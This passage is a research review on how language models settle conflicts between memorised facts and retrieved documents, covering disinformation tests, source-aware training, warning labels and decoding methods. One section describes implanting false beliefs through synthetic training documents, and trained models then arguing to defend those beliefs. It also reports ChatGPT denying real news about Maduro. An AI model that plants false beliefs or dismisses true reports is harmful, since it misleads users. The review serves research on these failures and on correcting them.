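Models normally aren't told the type of conflict, and the best model in the study identified it correctly only 65.3% of the time. Mistaking an update for misinformation is one of the worse errors. A page that contradicts eight older ones may be wrong, or it may be the only one written since the facts changed. A model that takes it for misinformation will disregard it, which is the benchmark's recommended response to misinformation and what ChatGPT did with the reports about Maduro. CONFLICTS has only five cases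 of misinformation, too few to measure how often this happens. Cattan and colleagues suggest that search engines keep most misinformation out of the top ten results.

### The case for resistance

Some governments try to get false stories into those results. The NPR and NewsGuard test, published in August 2026, examined how well chatbots resist them. Huo reports that the researchers took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, a neutral one and one that assumed the story was true, and asked six popular chatbots with web access all 30 questions.

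The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. The standard for a debunking was fairly strict, requiring a response to challenge the story at the start, analyze it accurately and reach the right conclusion. All six chatbots rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They failed less often than ordinary search results, which counted as failing when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood.

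Some of the good answers relied on provenance. When the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers appeared to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited data. This is better than rating each site that carried the numbers, because it identifies their common origin.

Meta AI made the opposite mistake with a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It credited the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer. The magazine's reputation had made the forgery more persuasive, and Meta AI passed the forgery on by faithfully attributing the claim to its apparent source.

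Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate answers more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Similarly, in the NPR test, Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed than when it succeeded.

Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. The test also didn't measure whether chatbots wrongly reject true stories, because all 15 stories were false. A chatbot that rejected every startling claim would have done very well, even if it also denied that US forces had captured Maduro.

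## Training models on documents marked with their source

These labels are attached to documents that a model reads while answering, but the beliefs stored in its weights have no labels. If a model could recall that it learned from a notice dated 2022 that Paul Dent was mayor of Eastmere, it could compare that date with the date on the notice naming Ana Ruiz.

### Learning a document together with its identifier

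Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to give a model this kind of memory. Their method has two steps:

1. The developers write a unique identifier into the text of each training document. The model learns to predict the identifier along with the other words.
2. The model then learns to imitate example answers that end with the identifier of a supporting document.

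The example answers covered only half of the documents, and the main test used questions about the other half. Training had included those documents' identifiers but no examples of citing them.

The training data consisted of 100,000 short texts, each mixing facts about two to four invented people. One text states that Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams. Its identifier is "bro-goo-aus-joh", from the surnames of the four people in it. When asked where Johnston works, the model should answer "Microsoft Teams" and add that identifier.

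The model's ability to cite depended heavily on where the identifier appeared. When it appeared once, at the start or the end of a document, the model could not cite documents outside the example answers. With the identifier at the end, the model learns to predict it from the whole document, but a question and answer contain only one fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence helped. The model then answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and in 47.3% of those cases its first choice of identifier was also correct. But this lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. Another version avoided the repetition by putting the identifier once at the end and having the model recite the rest of the document before citing it.

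The model also needed several versions of each document, with the sentences in different orders. Copying single facts into other documents improved its answers but not its citations.

Example answers in the second step train the model to increase

P(r | z) × P(c | r, z)

where z is the question, r the answer and c the identifier. The model produces the identifier after the answer, so it is really recalling a second fact, namely which document goes with this answer. In this experiment each fact belonged to just one document, so the document that supported an answer was also the one that had taught it. On the web, thousands of pages may state the same fact, and a model could name one that supports its answer but had little to do with its learning it.

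The experiment was also small. The model, TinyLlama, has 1.1 billion parameters, and every training sentence followed a template.

### Real documents and practice questions

*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on real text from Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, and on invented documents that the models could not have seen before. Each document's title served as its identifier.

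Placing the title after the text, as Khalifa and colleagues had done, barely worked. Huang and colleagues therefore had language models write practice material. Some questions asked about a fact in a named document, and others required an answer that combined several documents and cited each one. The practice material came to 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the 390 million in the original text.

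The table shows what percentage of the 7-billion-parameter model's citations were correct.

| Extra training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 20.0% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Documents with titles at the end | 24.1% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Documents, titles and practice material | 30.9% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 24.4% |

Wikipedia is the exception in the first two rows, probably because its titles are easy to guess. For example, the likely source for a question about Lora Johnston would be an article called "Lora Johnston."

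Repeating the documents was no substitute for the practice material. In a test on the invented documents, showing the model the same documents more often raised its success at naming a document when given the full text from 27.0% to 74.6%, but its success at naming the source of its own answers fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With the practice material, its success at naming the source of its own answers was 54.2%. Citations were still improving when the practice material reached 16 times the size of the original text, so more of it would probably improve on the figures in the table.

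A model can answer questions accurately without being able to cite the correct sources. GPT-4.1 scored 93.0% for accuracy on questions about the scientific papers, compared with 66.6% for the trained Qwen model, but none of GPT-4.1's citations were correct. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the software allowed Qwen to cite only titles that existed and could not restrict GPT-4.1 in the same way.

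About seven in ten of Qwen's citations were still wrong, which is a serious problem if the aim is to settle a conflict with a new document. A model that gets its source wrong might attribute an old belief about Eastmere to a recent notice, and then defend the belief more confidently than before. Since the software allows only real titles, the wrong citation would also look credible. Even a correct title helps to show that a belief is out of date only if the title includes a date or can be used to find one.

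Both studies mainly measure whether a model names the right document. They don't show that a model which can do this is more willing to accept a newer document that contradicts what it remembers. Huang and colleagues did combine remembered sources with retrieved ones. Remembered sources were more useful when the search worked badly, retrieved sources were more useful when it worked well, and combining them generally worked best. But a bad search in that experiment meant one that missed the relevant passage, which is a different problem from a model disbelieving a true report that the search found.

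### Warnings in the training data

A label could also mark a document as unreliable. Developers might hope that a model trained on a conspiracy website, with a warning added to every page, would learn what the site claims without treating its claims as true.

Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* describes a 2026 preprint by Mayne and colleagues that tested this. They chose six outrageous claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics in 9.79 seconds and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level programming textbook. For each claim, language models wrote thousands of documents that treated it as true, including newspaper columns and Reddit comments, with supporting details such as Sheeran's training schedule. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1 on these documents.

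Other versions of the documents had a notice at the top that the claims below were entirely false, or a warning beside a particular sentence not to accept it. Another version added the correct fact, for instance that Noah Lyles had won the race.

| Training documents | Average rate of belief in the false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Documents that assert the claims | 92.4% |
| Documents with warnings that the claims are false | 88.6% |
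| Documents with specific corrections | 39.9% |

The first two figures are for Qwen, and Ars Technica gives the other two only as averages. The preprint's term for the result is *negation neglect*. Repeating the warnings many times did not prevent it, and neither did presenting the documents as fiction or as the work of an unreliable source. The models also reasoned from what they had learned. When a user who runs 100 meters in 12 seconds asked who would win a race against Sheeran, models trained on the documents with warnings replied that Sheeran would win "by a massive margin".

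If the belief rates are comparable, the corrections removed more than half of the false belief, while the warnings removed almost none. Ars Technica describes the effect of the corrections as limited, and a belief rate of 39.9% is still far above 2.5%. Unlike "Sheeran did not win", which leaves open who won, "Lyles won" gives the model another answer to learn. Similarly, in Google DeepMind's experiments on date confusion, replacing the responsible examples worked and deleting them did not.

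In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had already found something similar with other false claims. They began each training document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed which parts were false. Neither version did much to reduce belief in plausible claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The warnings did weaken belief in the most blatant falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The claim that Sheeran won a gold medal is also absurd, but warnings against it may have failed because it contradicts far less of what a model has learned than a new law of gravity does.

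When Slocum and colleagues asked models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily picked out the notice and identified the documents as false. An inability to understand the warnings therefore doesn't explain why the models made little use of them in training.

The training objective suggests a reason. Let n be the warning and s the false sentence that follows it. Training on the pair reduces

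loss = −log P(n) − log P(s | n)

This formula rewards the model for producing s after the warning, but not for avoiding s when there is no warning. An ideal learner could distinguish the two situations, but the same weights handle both, so an update that makes "Sheeran won" more likely after a warning will tend to make it more likely elsewhere. A correction counteracts this effect by adding text that also makes "Lyles won" more likely.

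A model can learn false claims without believing them if it treats them as part of a role. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations whose standing instructions said the claims were false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the instructions, the model stopped acting as if it believed the claims. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents worked less well. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training on the conversations changed the model's role-playing behavior but not its normal answers. This explanation is a guess, but the result shows that framing can matter during training.

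### When a label does affect learning

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a model so that a label affected how much it learned from a text. They gave famous people random aliases and trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on short definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag that stands for the source. They also trained it on questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always fitted the person in the definition when the alias had one tag, and never did when it had another.

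The team then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, each marked with one of the two tags, but not on questions about them. Afterwards the model answered questions about an alias better if its definition had the tag that had been reliable in the first round of training. The tags were meaningless strings, so the model can only have learned the difference from that first round.

The effect was small, but it held up over 20 repetitions and grew with model size. The researchers could not explain why the model, when asked directly whom an alias referred to, did better on definitions with a previously unseen tag than on those with the reliable tag.

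In this experiment, the training data distinguished the two tags, because one predicted the answers to later questions and the other did not. A notice reading "the claims below are false" has no such link to later text unless the training data supplies one. Slocum and colleagues also varied the apparent credibility of their documents by attributing the claims to famous people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody. This made no clear difference to what the model believed after training, which depended on whether the documents stated the claim clearly and were consistent with one another.

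So a warning label is probably not a reliable way to train a model to describe a hoax without repeating it as fact. Stating what is true instead, or leaving the material out, looks more promising. The effect of a label that gives only a date is less clear. If dates are lost in training as warnings are, a model trained on a page headed "June 2024" would learn "Maduro is president" without the date. These experiments did not test that, and dates may work differently because, unlike warnings, they don't contradict the text below them.

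### How firmly an implanted fact holds

Slocum and colleagues mainly wanted to know how deeply a model believes what such training teaches it. They tested 24 false facts, including that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each one, a language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens that treated the fact as true, which cost around $80 with one of the models they used. They mixed these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the result. For comparison, they also gave the original model a persuasive prompt containing the false fact, and tried a technique that edits particular associations in the weights.

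Models used the false fact in related tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven, whether they got it from a prompt or from training. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 spent four turns pointing out contradictions and trying to convince each model that the fact was false. Models that got it from a prompt often gave it up, while models trained on it mostly kept it, except for some of the most blatant falsehoods. The trained models often argued back, citing supporting details from their training documents and trying to convince Claude that the fact was true.

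This looks very much like a refutation loop, and the researchers knew exactly where the belief had come from. Creating it took surprisingly little text, with belief in the false facts typically emerging between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. A fact such as who was president of Venezuela in 2024 must appear in far more training text, and it would be strange if a model held it less firmly. But Claude was arguing against a falsehood, mainly by pointing out contradictions. An outdated fact may contradict nothing else the model knows, which would make it harder to dislodge by argument alone.

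Telling the model that its training had included something false, and that it should answer from first principles, lowered belief only slightly. Longer reasoning did not consistently help either when the team tested Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, with varying amounts of reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. In one example, Qwen recalled that 350°F was common advice for baking a cake but still settled on 450°F. Models changed position partway through their reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. The team points out that current training may give models little practice at questioning what they believe, so later models could do better.

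The weakness of prompted beliefs also matters for corrections, because a news article in the input is a kind of prompt. ClashEval and later tests found that models easily adopt such material when they answer a single question, but Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that this acceptance may be shallow. If a user corrects a model with an article and then asks whether it is sure, the model could return to its stored answer even though the article is still in the conversation. The facts in Slocum and colleagues' prompts were false, so the models were right to abandon them, but a true report that contradicts a model's weights would create much the same conflict.

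### Finding the training documents afterwards

If a model can't reliably cite the source of something it learned, software can search its training data instead, without changing how the model learns.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) looks for passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data. It works with OLMo, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. An index lists positions in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows them, so the program can find the longest match for each part of the answer without reading all the data. It keeps long matches that contain unusual words, then ranks the documents by how well they fit the whole conversation. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes around 4.5 seconds.

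Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer or supports it. The words "Paul Dent is the mayor of Eastmere" could come from a page that continues "according to an old sign at the station". A model can also learn a fact from one page and express it in words that match another.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) at Microsoft looked for documents that support an answer even if they share few words with it. Their benchmark, FakeWiki, contains 3,537 invented articles in the style of Wikipedia. They trained nine open models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters on the articles and variants of them, then asked the models questions they had not seen in training. For each answer, a program had to rank the articles by how likely each was to be the answer's source.

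To make this hard, the team wrote an "anti-document" for each article. It has the same subject and style and much of the same wording, but the facts needed to answer the questions are missing or altered. A program that searches only for similar text tends to rank it highly. The team also disguised some questions, for example by surrounding them with irrelevant text or asking them indirectly.

Their best method trains a small neural network to give each pair of an answer r and a document D a score, s(r, D). The training reduces

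loss = −log( exp s(r, D⁺) / ( exp s(r, D⁺) + Σ exp s(r, D⁻) ) )

Here D⁺ is a correct document, and the sum is over wrong documents, including anti-documents. The loss is small only if the correct document scores well above the wrong ones. The table shows how often a correct document was among the first ten documents, averaged over the nine models.

| How the team asked the question | Best ordinary text search | Trained scorer |
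|---|---|---|
| Directly | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| As part of a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| With many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirectly | 12.0% | 17.7% |

Even the better method usually failed on indirect questions, and it chose from a collection tiny compared with OLMo's training data. Even when the top ten includes a correct document, someone may have to read up to ten articles to find it.

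### Support and cause

Li and colleagues stress that a high rank is evidence that a document supports the answer, not proof that it caused the answer. The ordinary text searches in their test use nothing from inside the model, so they would give the same ranking if a different model had produced the same answer by a lucky guess. FakeWiki also counts a paraphrase of the right article as correct, and the models were trained on the paraphrases too, so the score cannot be used to tell which version a model learned from.

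The direct way to establish that a document caused an answer would be to retrain the model without that document and see whether the answer changes. This is like removing the council's notice from the input, but it requires repeating the whole training run, which is far too expensive for a large model.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used an approximation. Training on a text pushes each weight up or down by some amount, and the list of these pushes is the text's gradient. If a training document and a correct answer push the weights in similar directions, then learning from the document should make the answer more likely. After several corrections and scaling each gradient to length 1, they define

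influence(document, answer) = g(document) · g(answer)

The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The researchers calculated this for a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million texts in its training data. As a check, they trained the finished model for one more step on a highly ranked text and measured how much the probability of the answer rose.

Gradients were best at finding texts that raised the probability, but BM25, a formula that scores shared words, was better at finding texts that state the fact. Many influential texts did state it, while others only gave the model more exposure to a name or a type of answer. For the prompt "Carleton College is located in the following country", a page about other American colleges might make "USA" more likely without mentioning Carleton. The influential texts and the texts that state the fact overlapped more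 in larger models and in those with more training. This check is limited because it measures how one more reading would affect a finished model, and the first reading may have had a different effect.

There may also be no single document to find, as with the reprints of the council's notice. If 50 pages name Dent as mayor, removing any one of them would probably change nothing.

The kind of tracing needed depends on the purpose. To check whether a model's belief is out of date, one only needs to find training documents that support it and look at their dates. If every training document that calls Maduro president is from before January 2026, those documents are not evidence against a later report of his capture, whichever of them the model learned from. Removing a false belief is harder, because deleting the pages that state it could leave others that encourage it. Both kinds of tracing require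 the training data, which only the developer has for most commercial models.

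## CounterRefine and other methods that make a model revise its answer

A system can also correct an answer without finding out where the model learned it. *CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026) does this with a second web search that includes the model's first answer in the query.

### A second search

The system works in four steps:

1. It searches the web with the user's question, collects up to five snippets and has the model write a short draft answer from them.
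2. It searches again with the question, then with the question plus the draft in quotation marks. If the question asks who, where or when, or for a year or number, it also searches for the draft alone. It adds up to five snippets from each search to the original ones.
3. The model receives the question, the draft and all the snippets. It must output KEEP or REVISE, a short answer and a snippet of evidence.
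4. If the model chose REVISE, a program checks the new answer against fixed rules. It rejects a revision that comes without evidence, shares too few words with the evidence, or lacks a date or number when the question calls for one. In that case the draft stands.

One question was who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The draft answer was Collin Roesler. The second search found a list of winners that named Annick Bricaud for that year, and the system changed its answer.

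The main test was SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that each have one undisputed answer. With a single search, GPT-5 answered 67.3% correctly, and CounterRefine raised this to 73.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 63.7% to 67.7%.

The GPT-5 figures seem inconsistent. The paper also gives an F1 score, which on SimpleQA averages the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The second share is never smaller than the first, so F1 can't be lower than the first, but for GPT-5 with a single search it is lower, at 58.6%. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the paper used a different formula. Claude's figures don't have this problem.

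Huang and Deng found that CounterRefine corrected 180 answers in the Claude run and spoiled only 8 that had been right, but nearly 1,400 questions still had no correct answer. We can infer little from this count about GPT-5, which could have spoiled more answers and still achieved its net gain. In one of the eight cases, the draft correctly gave the boxer Manny Pacquiao's wedding date as May 10, 1999, but CounterRefine changed it to 2000 based on a snippet from a timeline. The revision passed the final check because it contained a date and matched its evidence.

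It is unclear how much the special queries contribute. On 300 questions from another benchmark, HotpotQA, Claude scored 76.0% and GPT-5 71.7%, and neither score changed when the second search used only the original question. Replacing the keep-or-revise step with a simple reconsideration gave 74.7% and 72.0%. Huang and Deng therefore don't claim that each component adds much in every setting.

Putting the draft answer in the query might even do harm if that answer is outdated. A search for the president of Venezuela that includes "Nicolás Maduro" will return many pages from his years in office. The search with the question alone offers some protection against this.

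CounterRefine removes two conditions that probably prolonged ChatGPT's argument about Maduro. The system fetches the evidence itself, and the model that decides receives a short draft instead of a long series of its own rebuttals. But the final check applies only to revisions, so a model that classifies a news report as fake can output KEEP without having to justify that choice. Favoring the draft is sensible when most drafts are right, as they were on SimpleQA, but the draft is wrong in a refutation loop about real news.

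### Subtracting the answer from memory

*Context-aware decoding* leaves the model less choice, because it changes the scores from which the model picks each token. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA a document stating that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, then asked how many World Cups Argentina had won. The model still answered "Two".

Their method calculates the score of every possible next token twice, once with the document in the input and once without it. The new score is

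(1 + a) × score with the document − a × score without it

The number a sets the strength of the adjustment, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues used a = 1 for conflicts between a document and the model's memory.

Suppose a model has learned that Paul Dent is mayor of Eastmere, and it then reads the town council's notice naming Ana Ruiz as mayor. The scores below are invented, and each name counts as one token.

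| | Score for Dent | Score for Ruiz | Probability of Ruiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the notice | 4 | 1 | 5% |
| With the notice | 3 | 2.5 | 38% |
| Context-aware decoding, a = 1 | 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 | 2 × 2.5 − 1 = 4 | 88% |

The notice narrows Dent's lead from 3 to 0.5, so Dent is still the answer. Context-aware decoding amplifies this shift, and Ruiz overtakes Dent at any a above 0.2.

Suppose instead that Ruiz is the mayor, the model gives the right answer without any document, and somebody forges a notice naming Lena Moss. Ruiz now has the scores that Dent had, and Moss has the scores that Ruiz had. Ordinary decoding would still favor Ruiz, with a probability of 62%, but context-aware decoding would give Moss a probability of 88%. The formula amplifies whatever change the document causes, whether or not the document is true.

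*Trusting Your Evidence* counted this harm as success in one of its main tests, NQ-Swap, which replaces the correct answer in a document with a random name and rewards the model for repeating it. The method raised the score of the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA from 9.6% to 37.7% on this test, and from 23.8% to 34.0% with unaltered documents. The 11-billion-parameter version of FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, already repeated the random name 73.0% of the time. The method raised its score by only 4.1 points on altered documents and lowered it by 3.0 points on unaltered ones. ClashEval suggests that many later models also follow documents so readily that increasing the documents' influence further could do more harm than good.

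Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, express this method and its successors in one formula:

P(y) ∝ P(y without the document)^(1 − t) × P(y with the document)^t

Ordinary decoding has t = 1. Values between 0 and 1 give a compromise between memory and document, and values above 1 go beyond what the document alone would produce. Context-aware decoding has t = 1 + a, and its effect has no upper limit. In the example, each further unit of a moves the scores another 2.5 points towards the document's answer.

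Several successors adjust, token by token, how strongly they push the model toward the document. AdaCAD pushes harder when the predictions with and without the document differ more. Jiang and colleagues show that AdaCAD and two related methods still mostly operate above 1, so they vary the strength of the push but not its direction. Tao and Agrawal, in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, address a narrower problem, in which an uninformative document spoils a correct answer. In that case, their method goes back to decoding without the document. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) describes a method that predicts conflicts from the model's attention and adjusts the push to their severity, but still aims to make the answer follow the document.

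Jiang and colleagues also propose a method that can move the model toward the document or away from it. At each token, it compares the model's highest token probability when it has the document and when it doesn't. If the document makes the model more confident, the method sets t above 1, and otherwise below 1. They tested it on facts that the model knew but the document stated incorrectly. Existing methods kept the correct answer less than 6% of the time. The new one kept it 16–33% of the time across four model families, so the model still lost the correct answer in at least two thirds of cases. The method didn't reduce accuracy when the document was right.

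The method treats confidence as a sign of truth, so it can also wrongly favour the model's memory over genuine evidence. In the Eastmere example, the notice is genuine, but the model's top answer has a probability of 95% without it and 62% with it. The method would therefore lean towards memory and keep Dent.

No adjustment of this kind could get both Eastmere cases right. The true notice about Ruiz and the forged notice about Moss produce the same two sets of scores, so any rule that uses only those scores must accept both or reject both.

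### Choosing case by case

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMargin*, have a model write one answer from memory and another from 20 retrieved passages, and then choose between the two. Let m be the answer from memory, r the answer from the passages, q the question and D the passages. They write ℓ for the average log-probability of an answer's tokens and calculate

M = [ℓ(r | q) − ℓ(m | q)] + 0.5 × [(ℓ(r | q, D) − ℓ(r | D)) − (ℓ(m | q, D) − ℓ(m | D))]

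The system chooses r if M is greater than −1.5. The first pair of square brackets compares how plausible the model finds the two answers before it reads anything. The rest measures how much the question adds to each answer's probability once the passages are in the input. Subtracting the probability given the passages alone reduces the advantage of a name that just appears in them often.

On two sets of complex questions, Llama 3.1 8B had an average F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 37.3 when answering from memory and 36.3 when using the passages. TrustMargin, which chooses between the two answers, scored 42.6. Always choosing the better answer would have scored about 50. TrustMargin picked the better answer 60% of the time when that answer came from memory and 76% of the time when it came from the passages.

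These documents were ordinary search results, many of them distracting, and the formula works better for them than for startling news. Suppose someone asks who leads Venezuela, and the model, answering from memory, gives "Maduro" an average log-probability of −0.1 and "Rodríguez" −6.1 (these numbers are also invented). The first part of M is then −6, so the second pair of square brackets must come to more than 9 for the system to accept Rodríguez. The question must therefore raise the probability of each token of "Rodríguez" about 8,000 times as much as it does for "Maduro". As a result, TrustMargin makes a correction hardest to accept when the model is most confident in an outdated answer.

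*SPARK* controls the balance inside the network, through the feed-forward parts that seem to store many of a model's facts. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, multiply the output of each feed-forward part by a factor α before adding it to the running list of numbers h:

new h = h + α × feed-forward(h)

The factor α can range from 0 to 2, so it can weaken or strengthen stored knowledge. Small add-ons calculate α for each layer and token. Training changes only these add-ons, which amount to less than 0.01% of the model's size, and rewards answers that match a reference answer.

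SPARK raised Qwen3-1.7B's average F1 on six question-answering datasets from 56.0 to 67.0, although ordinary fine-tuning also reached 65.5. The larger Qwen3-8B improved only from 75.1 to 75.9. On ConFiQA, a benchmark of conflicts between documents and memory, SPARK raised the larger model's score on multi-step questions from 21.3% to 30.3%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 11.7%. SPARK lowered the small model's score on a general knowledge test by only 1.2 points, compared with 5.1 for full fine-tuning.

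What SPARK learns about trust depends on the training examples. If the reference answer nearly always agrees with the document, the reward will favor rejecting the model's stored knowledge. Li and colleagues list this dependence on the examples and the reward as a limitation.

### Training a model to attend to the input

In *REFO*, an AAAI paper, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models, without human labels, to rely on documents. In each round, they took 1,000 questions, each with a matching passage, and the model answered each question once with the passage and once without it. A separate program scored how well the passage supported each answer, and the team kept the pairs in which the answer written with the passage scored clearly higher.

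They then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make one response more likely relative to another. The preferred response was the one written with the passage. In further steps, they preferred the model's new answers to those of its previous version, again only if the new answers scored higher.

A variant of the method also used the *lookback ratio*, which is the attention a model pays to its input divided by its total attention to the input and the words it has already written. The variant gave more weight to pairs whose preferred answer had a high ratio. It learned faster, but its final results weren't consistently better.

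| Llama 3 8B | Before training | After REFO |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a true document | 80.2% | 92.0% |
| NQ-Swap, where the document contains a planted false answer | 73.5% | 90.1% |
| ConFiQA, questions with several conflicts | 33.7% | 74.0% |

Training made the model much better at using true documents. It also made the model repeat planted falsehoods nine times out of ten, which the paper lists under "robustness". ClashEval would have counted this as an error. In one of the paper's examples, a passage claims that a single season of the television series *Chicago Fire* has 775 episodes. The lookback ratio rises from 0.45 to 0.75 after training, so the model pays more attention to an obviously false figure.

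The program that scored the answers measured only whether the passage supported them, so nothing in the training rewarded a model for detecting that a passage was false. This is risky for a model that reads the open web, though it may be fine for a company assistant that answers only from internal manuals.

### Comparing claims one by one

Making a model follow documents can also make it misread them. In *FaithfulRAG*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) classified the errors on two sets of questions whose documents contradicted the model's memory. The document's answer counted as correct.

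| Questions and method | Kept the answer from memory | Took a wrong answer from the document | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, no special method | 13.6% | 5.2% | 18.8% |
| MuSiQue, prompt to follow the document | 9.0% | 6.4% | 15.4% |
| MuSiQue, decoding that favors the document | 7.3% | 14.3% | 21.6% |
| SQuAD, no special method | 16.4% | 7.1% | 23.5% |
| SQuAD, prompt to follow the document | 9.0% | 14.1% | 23.1% |
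| SQuAD, decoding that favors the document | 9.0% | 16.4% | 25.4% |

Both remedies made the models less likely to favor their own knowledge over the text, but only the prompt on MuSiQue clearly reduced the total number of errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that suppressing a model's knowledge also weakens its ability to understand the text.

Their own method has the model first write down what it believes about the question and break it into single facts. A program splits the document into pieces and finds those closest in meaning to each fact. This search also finds pieces that contradict the model's beliefs, because "Paul Dent is the mayor" and "Ana Ruiz is the mayor" are about the same thing. The model answers from these pieces, judges whether they are enough, adds more of the document if they aren't, and then reasons to a final answer.

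With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the SQuAD questions rose from 69.5% to 86.3%. It also rose, from 95.2% to 96.6%, when the document and the model's memory agreed. On MuSiQue, ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy from 67.8% with no special method to 52.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to the model increasingly discounting documents that conflict with its knowledge, which is much like what happened in the Maduro conversation.

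*Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) uses a separate, small model with 3 billion parameters to check the main model's answers against the retrieved text. The main model first lists several answers from memory, then receives a report on any conflict before it gives its final answer. With one Llama model, leaving out the report lowered accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 63.9% to 60.3%. If the main model cannot reconcile its remembered answers with the retrieved text, it is supposed to express uncertainty.

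The same work found faulty answer keys, a problem that affects many of these tests. In a sample of 1,000 Natural Questions items, 240 keys needed repair, about four fifths of them because the answer was out of date. On questions with outdated keys, a model loses points for correctly adopting a newer document's answer and is marked right for repeating its old one.

### Checking the citations with another model

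*CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, uses an answer's citations to check it. A large model answers with citations, then a smaller model gets the same question and only the cited documents. If the two answers share enough wording, the system accepts the large model's answer. Otherwise it keeps the parts that match, adds new documents and has the large model try again.

In one example, the question was which film the actor Glenn Ford appeared in. The large model named *The Brotherhood of the Bell*, citing document 1, and *Heaven with a Barbed Wire Fence*, with no citation. The small model saw only document 1 and named only the first film, so the system dropped the second. The second film was also a correct answer, stated in document 2, but the large model hadn't cited that document.

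A small model suits this job because it has memorized less and so relies more on the text it is given. Across three datasets, CaLM beat earlier methods by an average of 1.5% to 7%. But agreement between the models shows only that the cited document is enough to produce the answer. If the large model had Ruiz's name in its weights and attached the council's notice afterwards, the small model would still get the same name from the notice. The models' answers would also match if the large model named Maduro as president and cited an article from 2025. CaLM explicitly assumes that its collection of documents is trustworthy.

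Citations that quote the exact passage, as Anthropic's do, let a human reader make a similar check by comparing the quotation with the claim, without searching the whole page. The quotation can still mislead if it leaves out a qualification that follows, and it doesn't show that the passage influenced the answer.

### Instructions about search results

Developers can also tell a model how to handle a conflict. Anthropic's system prompts tell Claude to search first and not to deny events after its training cutoff that it cannot verify, which would have ruled out ChatGPT's opening denial of Maduro's capture. But both instructions apply before a search has returned anything, so they don't cover the case of Gemini 3, which expressed doubt about its results after searching.

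Like context-aware decoding, telling a model simply to believe its search results assumes that those results are correct. In Lai and Huang's experiment, a prompt that gave the passage priority made o4-mini adopt far more false answers.

One prompt that Zhang and colleagues compared avoids this assumption by presenting the document as a narrator's statement and asking what the narrator believes. With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised agreement with the document on the SQuAD questions from 69.5% to 73.4%. The model can report that the notice names Ruiz as mayor without treating that as true. But if a user asked who the mayor is, they still need to know whether to believe the notice.

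### Support, influence and truth

Most of these methods produce an answer without a citation, so they can at best make the document support the answer or influence it.

| Method | What it secures | What it assumes about the documents |
|---|---|---|
| CounterRefine | Matching words in a snippet for a revised answer, nothing for a kept one | Strong evidence from a search is true |
| Context-aware decoding | The document's influence on the answer | The document is right |
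| Jiang and colleagues' method | The influence of whichever source gives the more confident prediction | A document that raises the model's confidence is right |
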